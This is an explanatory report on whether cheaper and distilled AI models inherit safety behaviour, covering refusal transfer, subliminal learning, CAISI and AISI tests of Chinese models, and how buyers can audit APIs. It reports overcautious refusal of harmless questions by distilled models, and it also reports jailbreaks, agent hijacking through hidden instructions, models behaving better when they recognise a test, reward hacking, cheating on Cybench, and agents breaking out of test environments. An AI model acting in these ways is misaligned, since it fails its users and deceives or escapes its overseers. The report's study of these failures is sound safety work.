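Suppose the teacher opens with a refusal 20% of the time and a helpful answer 80% of the time. If the later disagreement is 1 after a refusal and 5 after a helpful opening, the weights are $0.2 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.074$ and $0.8 \times e^{-5} \approx 0.005$. The student then trains towards refusing about 93% of the time.

The more common version compares the two models one token at a time and ignores later tokens. With the same teacher and prompts, it brought the student's refusals closer to the teacher's, so the student refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones. This shows that a student can learn something about which requests its teacher refuses, as well as how it refuses them. However, this method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which a company distilling a rival's closed model usually can't get. The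 prompts also included thousands of harmful requests.

### Transferring refusal on purpose

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) strengthened a student model's refusals through on-policy distillation, using only 100 harmful prompts. The teacher was a copy of the student in which they had amplified the internal direction that governs refusal. This copy refused everything, including harmless requests. To keep the student from learning to refuse harmless requests too, they trained it only on harmful prompts and restricted the loss to the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusing.

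| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Harmful compliance here is an average over seven tests, and general ability is an average over five. Harmful compliance fell a lot in the Qwen models and only a little in the Llama models. More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's drop came from SORRY-Bench, where its rate fell from 19.3% to 7.3%. The students still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before, so they hadn't picked up the copy's blanket refusal.

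The experiment shows that distillation can pass refusal from teacher to student without much loss of ability. It doesn't show that a cheaper model would acquire a stronger model's safety, because the teacher was no stronger than the student and came from the same weights. All four students also had low rates of complying with harmful requests before distillation.

### Reasoning students with the same teacher

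The effect of distillation on safety also depends on what testers measure. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to chat models of the same size and family. It also tested three small s1.1 models, which were trained on a much smaller set of R1's reasoning traces.

| Measure | Chat models | R1-Distill | s1.1 |
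|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% | 4.46% |
| Personal details leaked under one attack | 96.53% | 49.70% | 88.17% |
| Toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% | 41.93% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.52% | 32.00% | 82.73% |

The R1-Distill models gave stereotyped answers about twice as often as the chat models but leaked personal details about half as often. They also refused nearly a third of the harmless ethics questions, yet they safely handled only about 20% of a set of adversarial harmful prompts, compared with about 80% for the chat models. A single safety score would not show that the distilled models refused both too much and too little.

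Kini and colleagues describe such changes as the effect of turning a chat model into a reasoning model. This is misleading for the four R1-Distill students, because DeepSeek built them on base models. The students never had the safety training of the chat models in the comparison, so any refusals they learned had to come from R1's samples. The results show how safe the finished students were, but not how much safety was lost through distillation.

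The s1.1 column gives reason not to predict a student's safety from its teacher. Both groups learned from R1's reasoning, yet one leaked far less than the other, and one produced twice as much toxic text. The choice of examples and the student's starting point must account for much of the difference. The problem is not specific to distillation either, since three models that Kini and colleagues classed as trained by reinforcement learning gave stereotyped answers 14.40% of the time, more often than either group of students.

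### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, the student's behavior could have come from something visible in the training text or from ordinary forgetting. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described another route, subliminal learning, in which a teacher's trait can reach a student through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest without showing it the instruction. The student often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal.

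Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student shared a base model, and a simplified version of their argument shows why that matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. If $\Delta$ is small, the two models' outputs on any prompt differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

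$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also fails if the student and teacher have different starting weights, because the student's outputs then respond differently to changes in its weights.

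Even with a shared base model, the result depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training was confined to a very small set of added weights. More unique examples also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not. Developers can't assume that limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model will keep hidden traits out, because such limits can strengthen the transfer.

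### A student with a different base

Later work has found that subliminal learning can cross between different models, but only weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of very small models on number sequences. They counted a run as transfer if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

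| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians in the table exclude runs in which the student didn't beat every control, so a typical student with a different base gained even less than those medians. But the largest gain between different architectures was 18.9 points, so a stronger effect is possible.

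Other experiments found no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models, and no student's preference rate rose by more than 1.3 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions, and students were trained on those answers. A student that was the same Qwen model got better at counting letters, but one from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

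When a company distils a rival's model into a different base model using answers to harmless questions, the student is therefore unlikely to pick up much of the rival's safety training by this route, and equally unlikely to pick up the rival's hidden faults. The student can still learn refusals and careful reasoning if they appear in the text.

Traits also pass more easily through natural language than through lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a preference passes between model families through ordinary answers, even after a filter has removed every visible mention of it. Follow-up work found that readers could often detect faint traces of the preference in those answers, which may explain why the student didn't need the same base model as the teacher.

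The risk of subliminal learning is greater inside a single company. The specialists that DeepSeek merged into DeepSeek-V4, for example, shared a base model. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used, passed on preferences more consistently than number sequences did, and with less training. If one specialist had a hidden fault, the merged model might acquire it even from harmless training text. The effect should be weaker between a laboratory's large and small models, because they usually have different weights.

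### How much of a teacher's weakness gets through

König and colleagues also measured how students trained on a teacher's harmless answers become less likely to refuse harmful requests as the teacher's own refusal is weakened further. They trained several students for each teacher, weakening the teacher's refusal by a different amount each time. The table gives harmful compliance on 100 test prompts and omits the weakest setting.

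| Weakening of teacher | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Slight | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They summarise each result as a ratio, the student's rise in harmful compliance divided by the teacher's. For the most weakened Qwen teacher this is

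$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

so about 61% of the damage got through. The Qwen ratio rose steadily from 0.32 with slight weakening. Llama students picked up almost nothing until the teacher was complying with nearly every harmful request, and then the ratio was 0.25 to 0.32. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's own safety training resists the effect up to a threshold, but two models are too few to show what sets that threshold.

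The numbers are also rough. With 100 prompts, the 25% for the Llama student has a margin of error of about 8 points, and 19% of the most weakened Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so the study shows how transfer changes with damage to the teacher but not how it changes with model size. It also doesn't test whether a teacher with unusually strong refusal would make its students safer through harmless data.

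### Larger students, honesty and long tasks

The largest student in any of these experiments had 35 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and K3.1 Pro each have more than a trillion. Given the same examples, a larger student might learn better which requests its teacher refuses, as larger students learned more mathematics from R1. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up tests don't settle this, because harmful compliance after distillation rose by 0.9 points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by 6.8 points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama.

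The experiments also stop when distillation ends. A developer can add its own safety training afterwards, so a distilled model that refuses too few harmful requests might still become a safe product. None of these studies measured whether distillation makes that later training harder or easier.

Refusal is the easiest part of safety to test, because a judge only has to read one request and one answer. Honesty has received much less attention. The closest evidence comes from Kini and colleagues, who asked models about events after their training data ended, where a model should usually admit that it doesn't know. The chat models declined to answer 24.5% of the time and the R1-Distill models only 8.2%. The s1.1 models declined 77.4% of the time, but they declined nearly as many questions about earlier events, so they had learned to refuse rather than recognise the limits of their knowledge.

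Developers usually discard the teacher's failed attempts, which could make the student more likely to be dishonest in long tasks. If the teacher honestly reports that it couldn't fix a bug, that report is discarded along with the failed attempt, and the student sees only successful attempts. It might then learn to claim success whether or not it has finished the work. No experiment here tests this, or gives a student tools and hours of work in which a harmful step might come up only halfway through. A student could match its teacher on every refusal test and still behave differently in such tasks.

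## Safety tests of cheaper models already released

Tests of a released model measure its behavior after all of its training, including any safety training that its developer added after distillation. They cannot show which stage of training caused that behavior.

### Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network

The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly after Moonshot launched it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, one of which was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack.

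| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is a better measure. K3's other nine attempts must have ended around step 15. The network is also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and its builders included a route for the attacker to find.

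In the other test, ExploitBench, the model has to turn each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a gap of a few points between two published scores may not reflect a real difference between models.

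K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The US models attempted it too, but the testers ran them without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to measure their full ability. The assessment therefore shows that K3 was well behind in hacking ability, but it can't be used to compare safeguards, because it doesn't report how often the public versions of the US models would have refused the same tasks.

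### Testing models as the public gets them

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 comes closer to a fair comparison of safeguards. For the safety tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models with the protections ordinary customers encounter. It ran the Chinese open-weight models without extra protections, as a company hosting them on its own servers might.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended heavily on how CAISI put the request. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. But GLM-5.2 never refused when it worked as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each.

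Defenders develop exploits to test their own software, so a model that helps with this isn't necessarily malfunctioning. However, an attacker can leave the malicious purpose out of the request. A developer that published only the first result would make GLM-5.2 look much more restrictive than it is.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the US ones. CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model as much as a detailed correct one.

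These results are useful to someone choosing between products, but less so for judging whether a cheaper model's safety training is as good as a frontier model's, because a US model's low score could come from its weights or from a classifier that blocked the answer. Rerunning the tests on the US models with the classifiers off would separate the two causes. CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the classifiers off for its capability tests.

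GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was no stricter about offensive work. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment that was not identical. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never past those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic sells the Claude models, which were tested with their safeguards on.

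### Hijacking and harmful requests in 2025

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It included tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent abandon its user's task and do something harmful. CAISI reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions.

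Two of the rates in the table come from press accounts of the full report, in Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

| Behaviour in the test | DeepSeek model | US comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sent phishing emails after a hijacking attack | V3.1: 48% | GPT-5: 0% |
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes after a hijacking attack | R1: 37% | US models: 4% |
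| Complied with openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | US models: 8% |

These gaps are too wide to be chance, though CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose Secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement gives only a single average for the US models in the jailbreak test, so readers can't tell whether the cheap ones, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, resisted jailbreaks as well as GPT-5 did. The results therefore can't separate the effect of being cheap from the effect of coming from DeepSeek.

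The results also don't show why the DeepSeek models complied. If DeepSeek hadn't trained on an American model's answers, the results would suggest that it did little safety training, or did it badly. That would still be possible if it had, but the results would then suggest that this training didn't pass on the American model's tendency to refuse.

CAISI's later results make the hijacking problem look fixable. Public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2 in the July 2026 tests, which used the best of 31 attacks for each model and situation. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed models. CAISI's main evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model about eight months behind the frontier, covered ability and cost but not safety.

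### Political censorship

In the September 2025 evaluation, the DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the US models. TechRepublic reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 went along with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models.

Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. Each score was the share of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores directly with its September scores. Its published evaluation of K2 Thinking has no results on hijacking or harmful requests, and the censorship score doesn't measure the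 model's safety in either area.

A model that had only inherited its behaviour from Claude or ChatGPT would be unlikely to answer this way, so at least some of the behaviour must have come from the Chinese developers' own data and training. A filter on DeepSeek's website can't be the cause, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines.

The developers may not have intended all of it, because a base model trained on a lot of Chinese state media could pick up the same claims. This would also help explain why the scores were higher in Chinese. Outright refusals to discuss a subject are harder to explain that way. None of this rules out distillation, because a developer can train a model on a rival's answers and then train it to treat certain subjects differently.

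Censorship also shows that developers can shape a model's answers on subjects they care about. DeepSeek's weak refusals of malware requests may therefore reflect the company's priorities more than its skill. The figures don't show that its political training was harder to bypass, though, because CAISI used a jailbreak to measure the 94% compliance rate.

Many American companies build on Chinese open-weight models, so they have their own reason to ask what distillation passes on. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a student on text from DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked both models about the detention of Uyghurs in China. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence the camps existed, while the student's was that the evidence showed the state had held people in them, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT had expected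 the student to pick up some censorship through subliminal learning.

CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits if buyers trust distillation. It says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models. Still, its result fits the controlled experiments, in which hidden traits rarely passed between different base models.

### Small models from frontier laboratories

A laboratory that makes a small version of its own model has the large model's safety data and the staff who produced it. That gives the small model a better start than a competitor's model would have, but it doesn't guarantee that the small model will behave like the large one. In tests by Kini and colleagues, even two groups of student models that both learned from DeepSeek's R1 behaved very differently from each other.

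Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at a third of the token price of the larger Sonnet 4.5. It tested Haiku separately and published a system card for it, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Haiku did better than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse.

The two models also had different safeguards. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under its stricter ASL-3 standard, which includes extra measures against helping people make biological or chemical weapons. It judged Haiku less capable of helping in this way and released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard. The safety test results are Anthropic's own, and an automated test covers only the situations its designers thought of.

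Many other releases have no published safety results to compare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for a named model in only 31 cases (3.6%), and the developer had published them by launch in only nine of those, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

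So many releases from nine companies probably include many variants and smaller versions, and for some of these the companies may have relied on tests of a larger related model. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, whose small models might also look bad in such a count. Companies may also test in private. For example, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing.

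Chinese developers disclose some problems in their technical papers. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes papers in which agents used network access that their test environments had left open, and sometimes crashed the company's own systems. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident at another company. Since many of the laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such incident happened.

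### How a good safety score can mislead

Developers can train a model for a safety test just as they can for a coding benchmark. If the test uses a fixed set of known attacks, the model can learn to resist those without getting better at resisting others. CAISI found this weakness in an American model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The model was among the best at resisting a public set of hijacking attacks, but it did much worse against new ones that testers wrote for it.

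Attacks that testers invent for each model are harder to train for, but they make scores harder to compare because one model may face a better attacker than another. Results from a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan suggest a partial solution, which is to reuse attacks that worked on the most resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that these attacks were particularly likely to work on weaker models too, but the reverse was not true. A tester who collects attacks from weak models could therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is.

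Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a capability score, then measured how strongly that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark across many models. The correlation was strong for several safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A cheaper model that matches a frontier model on general benchmarks will therefore tend to match it on these safety benchmarks too, even if its developer did no safety work.

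More capable models can also look less safe, as they did in the *Safetywashing* comparison on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a lower score counts as safer. Similarly, a weak model can look safe in a hijacking test because it fails to carry out the attacker's task. The US models in CAISI's 2025 tests were generally more capable than DeepSeek's, so incompetence is a poor explanation for their low hijacking rates.

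A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety testing that it thought it was being tested. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of real cases but recognises 60% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate would be

$$(1 - 0.6) \times 10\% = 4\%$$

A cheaper model that gives harmful help 6% of the time and never recognises a test would score 6%. It would look worse than a model that scores lower only because it recognises some tests and behaves better in them. Nobody knows what share of tests any released model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

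Testers can also miss unsafe behaviour if they check only the final answer. GLM-5.3 got the right answers when it copied code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, so a test scored on correctness would have counted those answers as successes. Help Net Security reports Irregular's warning that rewarding such answers in training could teach a model to break instructions more often.

### Frontier models fail these tests too

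In the Gray Swan competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against each model. With that many attempts, even a model that rarely fails would probably fail at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that failed only once in 10,000 independent attempts would have had about an 85% chance of at least one failure. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant.

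Frontier models also break the rules of tests. CAISI read transcripts of several models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, to see whether any had looked up the solutions online. It found three cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3, but none for DeepSeek's R1 models, Alibaba's QwQ or the Claude models it checked. Four cases are too few to rank the developers, and a model has to be fairly good at using the internet to cheat this way.

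The most serious incidents of 2026 involved American models. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Colville notes that OpenAI identified one main cause as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. He also cites a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team describes reward hacking as an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. If the team is right, both expensive and cheap models will have this problem.

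*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported in November that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. A month earlier, The Straits Times had reported no evidence that any Chinese agent had escaped its operators' control. Comparing the number of known incidents would be misleading, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs and other companies may not have. American laboratories also have some of the most capable agents, which are more likely to succeed when they try to escape.

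### What happens after the weights are public

When a closed model fails a safety test, its provider can add a classifier, retrain the model or withdraw it, but a developer can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction, a technique called abliteration. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals intact, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The UK's institute describes the danger from released weights as "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

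Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Nobody has published how many of those attacks a closed model would have refused to help with, so it is unclear how much the model's missing safeguards added to the misuse.

Some Chinese developers have responded by limiting what they release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Reducing an ability is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user has to train the model to regain the ability. K3.1 Pro's downloadable version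 still solved most of the tasks in Moonshot's vulnerability test, so it could give a capable attacker a lot of help.

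## How a buyer can check a model before building on it

A cheaper model that matches a frontier model on a public benchmark may not match it on the buyer's own work, since developers can inflate public scores in several ways. A coding or science score is no evidence of how the model handles harmful requests or hijacking, and it doesn't show whose outputs or weights went into the model. The score also applies only to the version tested, and a provider can change the model behind a product name without telling anyone.

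### The model that answers may not be the one named

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says DeepSeek looked for customers who were using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude.

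A distilled model writes its own answers, whereas a rerouted request is answered by someone else's model. Anthropic says both companies also saved some of the rerouted exchanges for training. Suppose Kimi could solve 60% of a buyer's test tasks and Claude 80%, and the provider sent a quarter of the tasks to Claude. The buyer would measure $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 80 = 65\%$, and Kimi would appear to get worse if the rerouting stopped.

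As with its distillation claims, Anthropic published no records that outsiders could check, and it doesn't say what share of either company's traffic it saw. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites unnamed people who say China's internet regulator is investigating both companies. An investigation suggests that the Chinese authorities consider the allegation worth checking, but doesn't confirm it. Tests in which CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines couldn't have included rerouted answers.

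A company can also simply build its product on another company's model. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's website, explains that the company continued the model's pre-training on code-heavy data, then put it through large-scale reinforcement learning.

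eWeek reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Cursor puts its own share at 85% for the next version, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. These shares don't measure how much of the model's ability came from Cursor, because Cursor's training built on what Moonshot had already taught the model. Cursor's work was still substantial. Rush reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's best result over several attempts as well as its average, which suggests that the model learned new ways to solve problems.

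### Auditing an API

Researchers call it model substitution when a provider advertises one model and serves another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant and a model from a different family, and notes that substitution might be accidental.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers identified 17 and tested three popular ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers also checked 24 of the resellers' endpoints (connections sold as a particular model) by comparing their answers to specially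 written prompts with those of known models, and 11 failed.

A failed check doesn't prove substitution, because such fingerprints are probabilistic. The drop in accuracy could also come from an unreliable service. The results cover three resellers, not official providers or services that disclose their routes. They are still a strong reason not to evaluate a model through an unofficial reseller.

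A provider that substitutes only some answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that needs only the text of the answers and the weights of the model the provider claims to be serving. The auditor sends about 200 prompts, then has a local copy of the claimed model read each answer and calculate how surprising it is. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the score is

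$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution. If an answer has an expected total surprise of 24 with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual total is 38, then $z = (38 - 24)/4 = 3.5$.

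Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its choices are. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If honest scores followed a normal curve, an average of about 0.3 answers in 200 would score that high. In practice, the auditor sets the threshold by running the claimed model locally under many plausible settings.

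TokenRhythm tested this on 26 endpoints that it had reason to consider honest and found a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of processor time. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test detected no cases when the substitute answered 10% of the requests and only 7% of cases when it answered 25%.

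*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents an older method and reports good results on full replacements, among other changes. TokenRhythm's adapted version caught none of the 10% substitutions.

These audits require the model's weights, so they suit a buyer who pays another company to host an open-weight model, but they can't be run on a closed model such as Claude. The audit requests also have to look like the buyer's normal traffic. If DeepSeek rerouted only customers using certain coding tools, as Anthropic alleges, a buyer testing with plain chat prompts would not have detected it.

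### Writing and running the test

A buyer first needs private tasks from real work and a way to decide whether each answer is good enough. Cursor, for example, built its CursorBench benchmark from its engineers' coding sessions. Rush says public benchmarks tend to have overly detailed instructions and small codebases, whereas CursorBench includes short, ambiguous requests that need hundreds of lines of changes across many files. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on it, but Cursor used the benchmark throughout training, so the score may overstate the model's ability. A buyer's own scores may also be too high if they adjust prompts to suit the test tasks, or try several models and keep the best. The buyer can avoid this by holding back some tasks and using them only for the final decision.

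The tasks shouldn't contain anything that would harm the buyer if it leaked. 林 advises removing personal data, trade secrets and working passwords, and recording the model version and actual cost of each run.

Next, the buyer runs both models on the same tasks with the same tools, instructions and limits on time and tokens. A second comparison, at equal spending, shows how much the lower price helps. If one attempt costs $1.00 with the frontier model and $0.20 with the cheaper one, the buyer can run the cheaper model five times for the same money. The extra attempts help only if the buyer can reliably pick out the one that worked, for example with a set of software tests.

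The buyer should then reword the tasks, change names and numbers, and include some harder than usual. A model that succeeds only with the original wording will be unreliable once employees start typing their own requests. But rewordings add less information than new tasks. If the buyer writes $m$ versions of each of $n$ tasks, and the results on versions of the same task have a correlation of $r$, the test is worth about

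$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

separate tasks. With 50 tasks, four versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 80 tasks.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a buyer tests both models on 200 separate tasks and gets these results.

| | Cheaper model succeeds | Cheaper model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model succeeds | 110 | 25 |
| Frontier model fails | 15 | 50 |

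The frontier model solved 135 tasks (67.5%) and the cheaper one solved 125 (62.5%), a difference of 5 points. Only the 40 tasks on which the models disagreed help to separate them. If $b$ is the number that only the frontier model solved, $c$ the number that only the cheaper model solved and $n$ the total, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{40 - 0.5}}{200} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

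The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on either side of the measured difference. The frontier model could therefore be anywhere from 11 points better to 1 point worse, so the test doesn't show which model is better. Two equally good models would split 40 disagreements at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

Comparing the models task by task already narrows the margin considerably. If the buyer had given each model a different set of 200 tasks and got the same two scores, the margin would have been about 9 points.

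If the same pattern of results held on about 300 tasks, the interval would just exclude zero. But a buyer who plans for 300 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting a true 5-point difference, because the observed difference will vary by luck. The table shows how many tasks would give an 80% chance, assuming the models disagree on a fifth of them.

| True difference | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
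| 10 points | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 620 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |

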